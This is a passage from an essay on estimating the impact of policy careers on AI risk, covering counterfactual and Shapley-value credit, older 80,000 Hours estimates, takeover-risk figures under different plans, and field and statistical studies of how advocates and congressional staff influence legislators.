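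80,000 Hours' civil service guide says readers need to be better than the marginal civil servant, the person who would get the job if they didn't. It calls this having an "edge", which could come from specialist knowledge, more evidence-based advice or more attention to the long-term future. 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* makes a stronger claim, that readers have a good chance of being better elected officials than whoever they would replace, partly because they probably know more than most people about catastrophic risks from AI. It acknowledges that people with different priorities might disagree. Supporters of the rival candidate, for example, would count the same difference as negative in their own calculation.

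Almost any political bet looks good without this discount. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* criticises the case that people on the Effective Altruism Forum made for Carrick Flynn, a researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022. It quotes the argument that even a chance of success below 1 per cent would be hugely valuable, because the White House's pandemic prevention plan could save trillions of dollars and millions of lives. Those savings are the value of the plan. Estimating the value of the seat also requires estimating how much one more supporter in Congress would raise the plan's chances, and whether the rival who won the seat would have supported it too. Flynn lost the primary with about half as many votes as the winner, but long shots usually lose, so the loss alone doesn't prove the bet was bad.

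### Sharing the credit

Another problem is that when a result requires several people's work, their counterfactual effects add up to more than the result is worth. Suppose one aide drafts a clause and a committee aide keeps it in the bill. The clause is worth 1 if both do their part and nothing if either doesn't. Each aide's counterfactual effect is 1, because the clause would have failed without that aide. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 2.

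The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. If the contributors arrive one at a time, each can be credited with the amount by which the total rises when they arrive. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of arrival. When the first of the drafter and the committee aide arrives, the total stays at 0, and when the second arrives, it rises to 1. Each arrives second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

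| Value of the two aides' work | Counterfactual credit (drafter, committee aide) | Shapley value (drafter, committee aide) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither achieves anything alone; together they achieve 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Either alone achieves 1; together they still achieve 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Drafter alone achieves 0.6, committee aide alone 0.2; together they achieve 1 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

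Counterfactual credit, given what other people are going to do, is normally the right measure for someone choosing a job. If another office is certain to get the same clause through, a second drafter adds nothing, but a Shapley value of 0.5 would still count in favor of taking the job. Shapley values are more useful to a funder adding up the achievements of several grantees, because otherwise five grantees may each claim full credit for the same law.

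Counterfactual credit can mislead people who are choosing at the same time. Suppose an outcome worth 1 requires both aides, and each could do work worth 0.7 elsewhere. Each compares 1 with 0.7 and goes to Congress, so together they give up 1.4 to gain 1. They could avoid this mistake without Shapley values by asking what they would achieve together.

The same question gives a rough check on the worked example. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that about 500 people work in AI safety governance. If each had an indirect value of 0.0054, their values would add up to 2.7 major decisions. That total would count some decisions more than once, but anyone who thinks the field will be lucky to change one major decision has reason to suspect that the individual figures are too high.

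### Career capital and harm

Counting career capital twice also inflates the result. Career capital improves the chances of staying, rising and acting well, which the indirect term already includes. Suppose the assistant's job doubles the chance of reaching a post with authority, from 0.1 to 0.2. The career capital that produces this increase is then worth half the indirect value of 0.0054, or 0.0027. Adding another 0.0027 to the full 0.0054 for "building a network" gives 0.0081, which counts the network twice.

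That example also shows that 0.0054 overstated the job's indirect value. If the aide would have had a 0.1 chance of reaching such a post by starting at a think tank, only the increase over that chance counts toward the congressional job, so its indirect value is 0.0027. A similar error can occur over a whole career. Someone who was a correspondent, then an assistant, then a committee aide might credit each job with the same decision made years later, although it happens only once.

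Career capital can also be worth little if the plan fails. *Party politics* says that the skills and contacts gained in the early years may be useful mainly in political and policy careers, so a failed politician may have fewer options than before. A calculation that considers only the successful path leaves out this risk.

Policy work can also do harm, which the calculation has so far left out. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* calls influence a "double-edged sword", because it is hard to know what makes things better and policies have unintended consequences. Harm is subtracted from the expected value. In the worked example, the 40 per cent of senior people who lose their original purpose have no effect. If a quarter of them would instead push an equally important decision the wrong way, the factor of 0.6 becomes 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the indirect value falls from 0.0054 to 0.0045.

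Rare disasters can matter more. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a clumsy campaign or a badly designed law does damage equal to half the value of a major decision. The expected loss is 0.005, about two-thirds of the combined direct and indirect value of 0.0074. An aide should count this risk even though it is unlikely, because the estimate also counts a chance of success that is about as small.

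People sometimes disagree even about whether the effect of policy work is positive or negative. The CeSIA essay calls for funding research that could prove its strategy wrong. Its example is that a takeover by humans might be worse than a takeover by AI. If so, a law that gave a few officials tight control over the most advanced systems could lower the risk of an AI takeover but raise the risk of a worse one by humans.

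### 80,000 Hours' older estimates

80,000 Hours made several such calculations when it was mainly comparing policy careers with earning money to donate. They estimate influence over government budgets, mostly in Britain.

The fullest is 80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician* (2014), by Paul Christiano, who later became known for work on AI alignment. It asks how much public spending a graduate of Oxford's philosophy, politics and economics course (PPE) could expect to influence by trying to enter elected office:

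£720 billion × 1/6 × 1/50 × 1/8 × 1/2 = £150 million

The £720 billion is the British government's budget in 2013. The 1/6 is PPE graduates' share of the influence held by MPs and ministers. These graduates made up about 5 per cent of MPs but 20 to 25 per cent of the cabinet and shadow cabinet. The 1/50 is one able and motivated graduate's share of their year's influence. The year had about 200 British students, perhaps a fifth to a third of them committed to a political career. The 1/8 is MPs' and ministers' share of influence over policy. Christiano gets it by halving the total three times, once each for the electorate, other people in party politics, and officials and regulators. The last 1/2 allows for everything besides policy that determines how government spends its money.

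He then divides the result by between 2 and 20, because politicians can't direct public money as freely as donors direct their own. The reduction is larger for unusual aims, which attract fewer allies, and for specific aims, which are harder to achieve through slow changes in norms and precedent. That leaves £7.5 million to £75 million. In 2014, someone aiming to prevent an AI catastrophe would have been near the bottom of that range, because the aim was both unusual and specific.

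Christiano calls the model extremely crude and says the error is at least roughly an order of magnitude. He had found no academic consensus on how to divide influence over policy, and the three halvings rest on a few political memoirs, the news and a textbook. Dividing influence into shares prevents two people from each claiming the whole budget, but it doesn't measure either person's counterfactual effect. If the next PPE graduate in line would have spent the money on the same things, the first graduate's £150 million makes no difference.

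80,000 Hours' *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?* estimated only the chance of reaching office. It used data on Parliament and the educational system to estimate the chances for someone with a strong academic background, an interest in politics and social skill, and put them as high as 1 in 3 for becoming an MP and 1 in 300 for becoming prime minister. This is the easiest part of the indirect term to estimate, because anyone can count how many people have held an office and what backgrounds they came from. Those counts don't show what office-holders did with their power, or whether someone else would have done the same.

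The civil service guide divides the British budget, about £802 billion by then, by the number of officials. That gives £2 million a year for each civil servant, £6 million for each one at graduate-scheme level or above, and £157 million for each member of the senior civil service. By the guide's guess, a talented official could improve how well the money is spent by 1 to 10 per cent, which might be worth hundreds of thousands of pounds a year in an important area. All three figures divide up the same £802 billion, so a junior official and a permanent secretary can't both be responsible for their full share.

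80,000 Hours based its estimate for Congress on conversations with government employees, who described several occasions when one aide on an appropriations committee, which decides how much agencies may spend, had raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. A senior official thought adding $100 million to excellent government programmes was worth about as much as moving $50 million to similarly promising programmes outside government. 80,000 Hours concluded that a committee aide in an important area might do as much good as moving tens of millions of dollars. It guessed that this was more than a foundation programme officer could influence in a year, or a very successful trader could earn.

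This estimate applies to someone who already has the job and is present when the money is allocated. A newcomer has to multiply it by the chance of getting that far. If that chance is 5 per cent, and the chance of then moving money that a replacement wouldn't have moved is 30 per cent, the $50 million becomes $750,000. Both percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would greatly reduce the figure. The stories are probably unrepresentative too, because people remember the aide who moved $100 million better than the many who moved nothing.

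Money is a poor measure for much of AI policy. A rule that makes companies test their models may cost the government very little and still matter more than a large research budget. 80,000 Hours' current guide to American AI policy jobs relies mainly on rules of thumb about career capital, important issues, sources of power, policy windows and personal fit.

### What political will might be worth

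Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated something much closer to the last factor in the formula, the effect on risk. He compares worlds that differ in how hard people try to prevent an AI takeover. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each AI company are trying to implement safety measures. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown in AI development. According to the CeSIA essay, he tentatively estimated the takeover risk at about 45 per cent under Plan D and about 7 per cent under Plan A, a relative reduction of about 84 per cent.

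Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. His newer figures put the risk at about 19 per cent under Plan A and still about 45 per cent under Plan D, a relative reduction of about 58 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, lists him as one of six authors. It sets out a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the aim as replacing a race with about a decade of slower, more transparent development.

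Even after the revision, the gap in takeover risk between the plans is 26 percentage points, far larger than anything in the worked example. But Greenblatt estimates the risk under a given plan, and someone choosing a job also needs to know how much the job would raise the chance of getting a better plan. Suppose an advocate's career raises the chance of moving from Plan D to Plan A by one in 100,000. The career then cuts takeover risk by 3.8 in a million on the old figures and 2.6 in a million on the new ones, so the revision removes about a third of its value. If the true increase is one in ten million, the career is worth 99 per cent less than the guess of one in 100,000 implies.

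The CeSIA essay similarly criticizes the framework for treating political will as fixed when people could try to change it. It adds that governments don't have to jump from Plan D to Plan A, because every step between them would help. This is plausible and makes an individual's contribution easier to imagine, but nobody has estimated how far an aide or advocate moves the world along that scale. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* objected that the scenario seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence, and wanted its political assumptions spelled out.

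### Using the sums in an argument

The formula is most useful for identifying what people disagree about. Habryka and Gloor argued over whether people who had gone to Washington to gain influence would ever use it. In the worked example, the chance of using a post for its original purpose is 0.6. If the other middle figures hold, the indirect value exceeds the direct value as long as that chance is above 0.22. At 0.2, the indirect value is 0.0018, and drafting clauses now is slightly better. Gloor could therefore be right that some of these people will do valuable things even if Habryka is right that too many of them are waiting.

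People can use the same approach to test a plan before acting on it. Suppose someone calculates that a job is worthwhile only if they have a 40 per cent chance of running a committee's staff. They can then ask people who have worked in Congress whether that is realistic. Without the calculation, they might have said only that the job would "open doors", which is too vague to check.

But the result depends on guessed probabilities, and writing 0.0054 instead of "some chance" doesn't make the guesses more accurate. Two of the numbers can be based partly on outside evidence, since fellowship programmes have records of who stays in policy, and researchers have tried to measure how much one aide affects a member's legislative work. Estimating the chance that a particular office will face a major decision about AI requires forecasting both politics and technology. Estimating the chance of keeping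 one's original purpose largely means judging one's own character, which friends or former colleagues may be better able to do.

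## Field experiments on influencing legislators

Researchers can measure the chance that an office acts on what someone gives it, which was one of the guesses in the worked example. In a field experiment, they randomly choose which legislators get an email, a briefing or a phone call, then compare what those legislators do with what the others do. The legislators who weren't contacted show roughly what the contacted ones would have done anyway. Wasil had no such comparison for his meetings with congressional staff.

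### Emails about AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment closest to AI policy advocacy. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 offices, with an invitation to a webinar that December. The email had six versions. Some told a story, for example about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet. The control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also differed in whether they stressed economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical harm.

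An office counted as engaged if someone clicked on the story, the fact sheet or the webinar registration link, or attended the webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and narratives by 34 per cent. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held for both parties.

Both figures are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many control offices engaged. A 34 per cent increase would mean fewer than two extra offices per hundred if 5 in every 100 control offices engaged, and nearly seven if 20 did (both base rates are invented). The control offices also got an email from the same think tank, so the experiment compares kinds of email and doesn't show how much better an email works than no email. Part of the gap may exist only because a story is more tempting to click on than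 an organisation's home page.

Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged much more. An office that badly needs help may have nobody free to read the email, which is a problem for people drawn to the states because expertise is scarce there. People hoping to reduce catastrophic risk could easily read too much into the finding on ethical framing. The emails were about competition and present-day harms such as false arrest, and an email about extinction might have done better or much worse.

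The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT came out. Legislators have heard a lot about AI since then, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) describes early American AI policymaking as only apparently bipartisan. A story that appealed to both parties in 2021 may now seem partisan. The same material can affect the parties differently even on less prominent subjects. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) found this in a trial of emails to state legislators about childhood adversity.

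### Research in bills and posts

A click doesn't show that anyone used the information. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues looked for signs of use in the bills that congressional offices wrote. They randomised 96 offices in the 116th Congress, which began in 2019. For the treated offices, staff from a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration asked what each office was working on in child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers who knew the subject. Control offices were offered publicly available research materials.

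Congressional offices evidently wanted this kind of help. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes an earlier pilot in which ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers, analysis and other support.

In the six months after the trial's programme began, the offices introduced 405 child and family bills, of which 108 contained language about research evidence. Crowley and colleagues report that 23.3 per cent more treated offices than control offices introduced at least one bill with such language. About 65 per cent of all offices did so. If the groups were equal in size, the difference is about six offices if the 23.3 per cent is a relative increase, or about eleven if it is a gap in percentage points. Treated offices were no more likely than control offices to introduce a child and family bill of any kind, but the programme wasn't meant to make them more likely to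 do so.

The measure of research use counted bills that called for a new study as well as bills that cited findings. In AI policy these can be very different achievements, because legislators often avoid making a decision by asking an agency for a report. An aide who replaced a bill's safety testing requirement with a call for a study would have raised this measure while weakening the bill.

The trial also surveyed staff, most of them legislative assistants or in similar posts. Treated offices put 7 per cent more value on research as a way of understanding issues, but no more on using it directly to design policy or to defend a position they already held. The best-supported change is therefore in the vaguest of the three uses. Staff who had just received free help from researchers may also have felt pressure to be polite about research, so the bills are better evidence than the survey.

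The other half of the trial randomly assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to ordinary training materials on working with policymakers. Engagement with policymakers fell over the period in the control group but did not fall significantly in the programme group. Researchers in the programme also learned more about the rules on lobbying and came to think that engagement benefited their own research. In Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, Crowley and Scott contrast the programme with full-time fellowships, which place only a handful of scientists each year. For an AI researcher who doesn't want to leave the laboratory, a few well-arranged meetings may be an alternative to a year in Congress. But the trial didn't compare the programme with a fellowship, so it doesn't show which has more effect.

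A cheaper version of the idea uses email alone. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to treatment and 1,016 to control. Over about a year during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers sent the treated offices up to 75 emails with short fact sheets on subjects such as masks, violence and substance use. The outcome was the number of social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language.

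Treated legislators produced 24 per cent more of these posts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 48 per cent. The base rate was low. About 70 per cent of the legislators made no such posts in 16 months, and the control average was 1.36. Scott and colleagues estimate the total gain at 789 posts, or roughly one extra post for every four treated legislators. They didn't check whether the posts used the research accurately. One category, posts about creating or sharing new knowledge, became rarer. The abstract gives the fall as 31 per cent, but the rate ratio in the results is 0.31, which means a fall of 69 per cent.

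If posts are the aim, a quarter of a post is a poor result for 75 emails. The replies may have been more valuable, since each mailing led on average to about two substantial exchanges, such as a request to meet, a question or an invitation to testify. An AI policy researcher would probably be happy with two such exchanges from an afternoon's work, even if the other three thousand offices deleted the email.

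### Calls and emails from constituents

Two experiments measured effects on recorded votes. In 2011, a coalition in Michigan campaigned for a law requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly assigned members of the state's two chambers to receive no calls from the campaign or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill, and connected those who were willing directly to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

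Making more calls did not increase the effect. Bergan (2015) suggests in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that state legislators may hear from constituents so rarely on most subjects that even a handful of calls affects them. He also thinks the effect would be smaller on a more publicised or polarised issue. The anti-bullying bill did have opponents, including at least one conservative Christian group and some Republicans who thought it promoted gay rights, but it received little press coverage and few other people were campaigning on it.

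Bergan's earlier experiment, in New Hampshire, used emails. According to *Writing your representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, legislators who received about three emails each were 20 percentage points more likely to vote as the senders wanted. Three emails is a small number, but a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. Members of Congress each received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so three more would have gone unnoticed.

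The post also estimates the cost of changing the outcome of a vote on an AI bill. Including the value of volunteers' time, the estimate is $3.1 million for a bill in California and $58 million for a federal version of a law like SB 53. Put another way, about 19,000 messages would give a 1 per cent chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. The author derives an effect per message from the two experiments, scales it by population, and doubles the cost for Congress because it attracts more attention.

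The weak step is assuming that each message has the same effect. In Michigan, 65 calls had no more effect than 22, so the effect of a message depends heavily on how many came before it. The author warns that the model covers only campaigns of normal size and that the evidence comes from two experiments, each on a single bill. The dollar figures are best read as a reason to try such a campaign on a low-profile state bill, where conditions are closest to the experiments. They are of little use for predicting the results of a campaign on a contested federal bill when AI companies are also calling legislators.

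Winning votes also matters less than it seems to unless the result is close. A campaign that persuades 12 members of a 100-member chamber to vote yes gets the bill passed if 45 would have voted yes without it, but only widens the margin if 60 would have.

### Lobbyists and a legislative staffer

Advocates usually have only their arguments, since they lack constituents' power to vote a legislator out. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments that tested the effect of such arguments in two state legislatures. The experiments involved three lobbyists who already had good relationships in the legislature: a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues, a college's in-house lobbyist, and the president of a trade association for colleges. In the first experiment, the veteran briefed legislators face to face about bills, and the study measured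 whether they cosponsored the bills. In the other three, the lobbyists sent legislators information about education funding, and the study measured whether they tweeted their support.

| Experiment | Legislators | Support, control | Support, lobbyist | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Northern state, 2016 | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
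| Northern state, 2017 | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Northern state, 2018 | 196 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

The standard error indicates how far chance could have moved an estimate, and the true effect normally lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. The first three experiments are therefore consistent with a benefit of a few points, but not with one as large as the effect of the Michigan calls. The fourth is nearly uninformative because nobody in either group tweeted.

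Another arm of the first experiment is more relevant to anyone considering a staff job. A nonpartisan staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave other legislators the same information as the veteran did. Those legislators cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3 per cent in the control group. Camp and colleagues conclude that staff may be more credible than outside advocates.

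That may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. By chance, two bills that were popular anyway came up unusually often in the staffer's briefings. Adjusting for this shrinks the effect from over 10 points to 4.0, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. The gap between the staffer and the veteran is probably within the range of chance too. A similar trial that Zelizer ran with the same staffer the year before is better evidence that the briefings worked. In that trial, the briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points, in a legislature where nearly 10 per cent of members cosponsored a typical veterans' bill.

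Two other experiments that Camp and colleagues describe suggest that the setting matters. Yan found in 2020 that a phone call from an interest group's employee didn't make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have. Grose and colleagues found in 2022 that lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, but had no effect when the lobbyist made the same pitch inside the capitol. In a randomised experiment with congressional offices, Kalla and Broockman found that people described as donors got access more readily than ordinary constituents.

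The lobbyists' failure is only weak evidence against the view that advocacy depends on trust built over years, because each experiment tested only one or two contacts. The lobbyists also approached legislators late, when the bills were largely written. A lobbyist or an aide may have more influence by suggesting a clause to the person drafting the bill than by asking a hundred members to support the finished text.

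### From these results to a policy career

Together, the experiments show that outsiders can win attention, and sometimes votes on a quiet state bill, with few resources. None of them measured outcomes at the later links of the direct chain. Crowley and Scott do cite a review of thirty years of federal behavioural health bills, which found that bills referring to scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law. But offices probably take more care over bills they seriously mean to pass, which could explain both the references and the success.

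These experiments are also bad at detecting the kind of success that people in AI policy mostly hope for. They measure an average over many offices, whereas Wasil thought most of the value of his trip came from about four people. If a briefing leads one office in a hundred to champion a bill, a trial that briefs 50 offices has a 60 per cent chance of producing no champion. Camp and colleagues had to leave party leaders out of one Northern experiment, because the lobbyist couldn't risk not contacting them, and left leaders and key committee chairs out of another. Those are the people who could have done most for the bills. A null result among the remaining members is therefore weak evidence against approaching a committee chair, though it is a good reason not to email everybody.

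AI may be making the older results less reliable. A few letters may have worked in New Hampshire because each one showed that a voter cared enough to write. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) cite earlier research showing that legislators largely can't distinguish machine-written messages from human ones. They plan to study what happens once people know that a message may be machine-written. If offices start to discount all written messages, a phone call or a visit may become relatively more valuable.

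Daniel Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2025 conference paper on two experiments with generative AI in political outreach, and another on an experiment about AI governance in South Korea's National Assembly. The Korean study is a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between proposals whose features vary at random. It can show which kinds of AI law participants prefer, but not whether a visitor could change their minds.

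For someone choosing a job, the most serious gap is that none of these experiments randomised who holds a given job. They varied what reached an office but not who worked there. Even the Veterans' Caucus experiment tested only one staffer giving one set of briefings. Its control group shows what legislators do without a briefing, but doesn't show what they would have done if the runner-up for his job had briefed them. To estimate how much the individual aide matters, researchers have had to follow staff as they move between offices, without random assignment.

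## Statistical studies of how much legislative staff matter

Congressional aides' influence is hard to measure because their names don't appear on the bills they draft. If one office produces twice as many bills as another, the reason may be its aides, but it may also be an energetic member, a good committee seat or voters who want action. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether aides merely help members get more done or start and shape much of the work themselves.

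Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, make the most direct attempt to separate the two. They use House of Representatives payroll records from 2016 to 2022, covering 732 members and about 15,000 personal staff. Their main estimates rely on the roughly 2,800 aides who changed offices.

### Following aides who change offices

Suppose office A produces 12 bills a quarter and office B produces 6. An aide leaves A for B, and in the next quarter each office produces 9. The simplest explanation is that the aide adds 3 bills a quarter wherever they work. Without the aide, A would produce 9 and B 6, so the aide accounted for half of the original gap. The other half comes from the members, their districts and the rest of their staff. If the offices had still produced 12 and 6 after the move, the aide would explain none of the gap.

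A single move can mislead. A might fill the vacancy at once with someone who adds 2 bills, so that its output falls only to 11 and the departed aide looks less productive than they were. Congress is also busier in some quarters than in others. Kao and Ji therefore treat each office's output as a sum:

bills in a quarter = contributions of all current aides + contribution of the office itself + adjustment for the quarter + chance

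They estimate all of these together from thousands of moves. They then compare offices with above-median and below-median output, and estimate how much of the gap comes from aides. If the high-output offices average 20 bills and the others 10, a staff share of 40 per cent means differences in staff explain 4 of the 10 extra bills. It doesn't mean staff write 40 per cent of the bills, since aides may draft every bill in both groups.

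Aides don't move at random, which is the main threat to this design. A busy office might hire an aide who is improving quickly, and the office's later success would then partly reflect its good judgement. Kao and Ji look for signs of this and find none. An office's output doesn't drift before the aide arrives, and it changes in the quarter of the move. This doesn't rule out other causes that coincide with the move. For example, a member who has just become a subcommittee chair may hire an aide and start writing more bills in the same quarter.

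### About 40 per cent of the gap

| Method | Staff share of the gap in bills | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing high-output and low-output offices | 49% | 42–59% |
| Tracking output around each aide's first move | about 40% | varies by quarter |
| Bayesian model, movers only | 37% | 34–41% |
| Bayesian model, all staff | 63% | 59–69% |
| Predicting moves from outside events | 85.5% | very wide |

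Kao and Ji summarise these results as "at least 40%", although one of their main estimates is slightly lower. In the last row, they try to account for causes that coincide with a move by using moves they can predict from events such as the aide's previous boss losing an election. They treat the result only as a sign that the other figures probably aren't too high. The figure for all staff is higher because the estimates for movers count the work of aides who never leave an office as part of the office's effect. But to include people who didn't join, leave or move during the period, Kao and Ji have to assume that these people's contributions follow the same pattern as everyone else's.

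The staff share also includes the effect of anything that moves with an aide between offices. If a lobbyist follows an aide from one office to the next and keeps supplying draft text, the lobbyist's influence is counted as the aide's. The same would happen to the influence of an advocacy group that gives a sympathetic aide a finished AI bill.

The estimates become less certain as the bills become more important. For bills that get out of committee or pass the House, Kao and Ji put the staff share at only 20 to 25 per cent, which makes sense because committee staff and party leaders take over then. They report about 40 per cent for a score that weights important bills more heavily, but in an appendix table the share for important bills alone is 14 per cent, with a range that includes zero. The evidence that personal staff affect how many bills an office puts its name to is therefore much better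 than the evidence that they affect major legislation.

The figures may still change. In May 2026 Kao was still listing the study as a 2025 working paper, with the same abstract.

### Senior aides, junior aides and experience

Aides' effects vary enormously around the average. In Kao and Ji's Bayesian model, the median aide adds almost nothing to the bill count, mainly because only about a quarter of staff work in legislative roles at any time. But a handful of aides contribute about as much as a typical member.

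Job titles explain part of this. Legislative correspondents, legislative assistants and legislative directors are each roughly three to four times as productive as the same person would be in a non-legislative job. The figure for correspondents is imprecise, probably because some help write bills and others only answer mail. A legislative assistant still seems to affect output about as much as the director who supervises them, which is encouraging for newcomers.

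Chiefs of staff score far worse, at about a third of the level of a non-legislative job. But a bill count is an unfair test of a chief of staff, so this result is less discouraging than it looks for people who plan to rise. If a chief's good management led the rest of the team to write more bills, the chief's score would probably go up, but if the chief told the team to drop five trivial bills and write one serious bill on AI testing, the score would go down.

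Senior aides look more important when the measure is how far bills get. *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, by Montgomery and Nyhan, covers the House from 1997 to 2010. It tests whether two members who have employed the same aide have more similar Legislative Effectiveness Scores than their seniority, party status and committee posts would predict. The score combines the number of bills a member sponsors with how far each one gets and how significant it is. The average member scores 1.

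A member's score is weakly linked to the scores of members with whom they have shared senior aides, meaning chiefs of staff, legislative directors and people in similar posts. When those other members score one point higher on average, the member's own score is about 0.04 points higher. Including policy aides such as legislative assistants in the analysis weakens the link until it could easily be zero. However, members who have shared senior or policy aides vote slightly more alike than their party and district would predict.

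Similar members may hire from one another, so Montgomery and Nyhan ran two checks. The first was meant to show how similar members would look if hiring patterns were the only cause. It compared members who had shared lower-level staff and found no similarity in effectiveness. This group of staff excludes legislative assistants and those who deal with constituents, so the result doesn't show that junior policy aides have no influence. The second check compared members who would later share a senior aide but hadn't yet. That link was 0.027, which is statistically compatible with both zero and the main result of 0.043. Montgomery and Nyhan accept that they can't rule out hiring patterns as part of the explanation.

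The data also contain few moves between members to learn from. Only 12 per cent of the senior and policy aides held an equivalent post with two or more members, and fewer than 50 out of nearly 13,000 worked for both parties. Aides who take a first job with one party are therefore, in effect, choosing the party they will work for throughout their careers in Congress.

Staff experience helps in some offices but not in others. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) compared the total years each House member's legislative aides had spent in Congress with the member's effectiveness score between 1997 and 2013. For the average member, more staff experience went with only a slightly higher score, and the difference could be due to chance. Bigger staffs and staff budgets made no difference.

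Committee chairs were the main exception. For them, an extra seven and a half years of combined staff experience was associated with a one-point increase, equal to the average member's entire score. Chairs can get their own bills considered, so they have more use for an aide who knows how to advance a bill from there.

New members seemed to benefit too. In a member's first term, five more years of staff experience went with a score about 11 per cent higher, though the range runs from just above zero to 21 per cent. The link persisted in the second term and faded after that. Most of Crosson and colleagues' analysis follows the same member over time, which removes fixed differences between lawmakers, such as how keen they are. This can't be done for first-term results because each member has only one first term, so the link may arise because the most promising newcomers are better at attracting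 veteran aides.

Kao and Ji found no detectable return to experience among aides, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest gain. Together, these results give some support to the idea that aides become more useful with time if they end up working for a committee chair or a new member, but little support to a plan of simply staying in the job.

Some state legislators share aides. In the lower houses of Arizona and New Mexico, each aide serves about two members, and in Indiana about three. If aides coordinated the members they work for, those members should vote together more often, but there is no consistent evidence that they do. Among members of the same party across the three chambers, pairs with a shared aide voted alike about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for other pairs.

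The way these chambers manage staff may explain this. A central office assigns the aides and usually reassigns them to new members every session or year, and aides are expected to keep each member's business from the others. Staff turnover is also higher, at 38 per cent in the Arizona House and 76 per cent in New Mexico's, compared with 20 per cent in the US House. The votes show only that sharing an aide doesn't make two members vote more alike. An aide in Phoenix who understands AI could still strongly influence what one member introduces.

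### Why productive aides may still be replaceable

Kao and Ji find that staff within an office are highly substitutable. This doesn't necessarily mean that an individual aide makes little difference, because economists use the term to describe how people's work combines, which is narrower than whether they can be replaced. If aides were perfect substitutes, an office would get the same output from one aide with a skill of 4 as from two with a skill of 2. If they were poor substitutes, the office would need several good people because each would depend on the others.

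Kao and Ji measure substitutability with a parameter that equals 1 for perfect substitutes and is close to 0 when both sides are needed. The parameter is 0.79 among aides. By their formula, two aides with a skill of 2 each are worth about 4.8, compared with 4 for one aide with a skill of 4, so it matters fairly little how an office spreads its talent. The parameter is 0.13 between the staff as a whole and the member. An office with a member at 9 and a staff at 1 produces about a third less than one with both at 5, so an excellent aide can't do much for a member who has no interest in legislating.

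An applicant can't learn from these studies how good the runner-up is. The mover design in effect compares an aide with an unfilled job. If an aide adds 3 bills a quarter and the runner-up would have added 2.5, the payroll data would show a contribution of 3 bills, although hiring the aide instead of the runner-up added only half a bill.

Staff can matter a great deal together even if one junior aide matters little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose again that staff explain 4 bills of a 10-bill gap. The average office in the data has about 13 staff. If one in four does legislative work, about three people account for the 4 bills, or about 1.3 bills each per quarter. That figure compares an aide on a productive team with one on an unproductive team. The difference between an office's first and second choice for the same post is probably smaller.

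Junior posts also have a ready supply of candidates. On any given day, nearly one in five people working in a congressional office is an intern paid by the House, according to First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*. Offices prefer to hire people with experience in Congress, so interns are the obvious candidates.

They need that supply because aides leave so quickly. In Kao and Ji's data, the average aide stays in Congress for just over two years, holds each job title for 1.3 years and earns a little under $45,000 a year. An aide one standard deviation more productive than another leaves Congress about five months sooner. Many of those who leave stay in policy, often as lobbyists, so their policy careers last longer than their time in Congress. But spending a decade rising through the House is unusual, and employers elsewhere will probably try to hire away aides who are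 good at the job.

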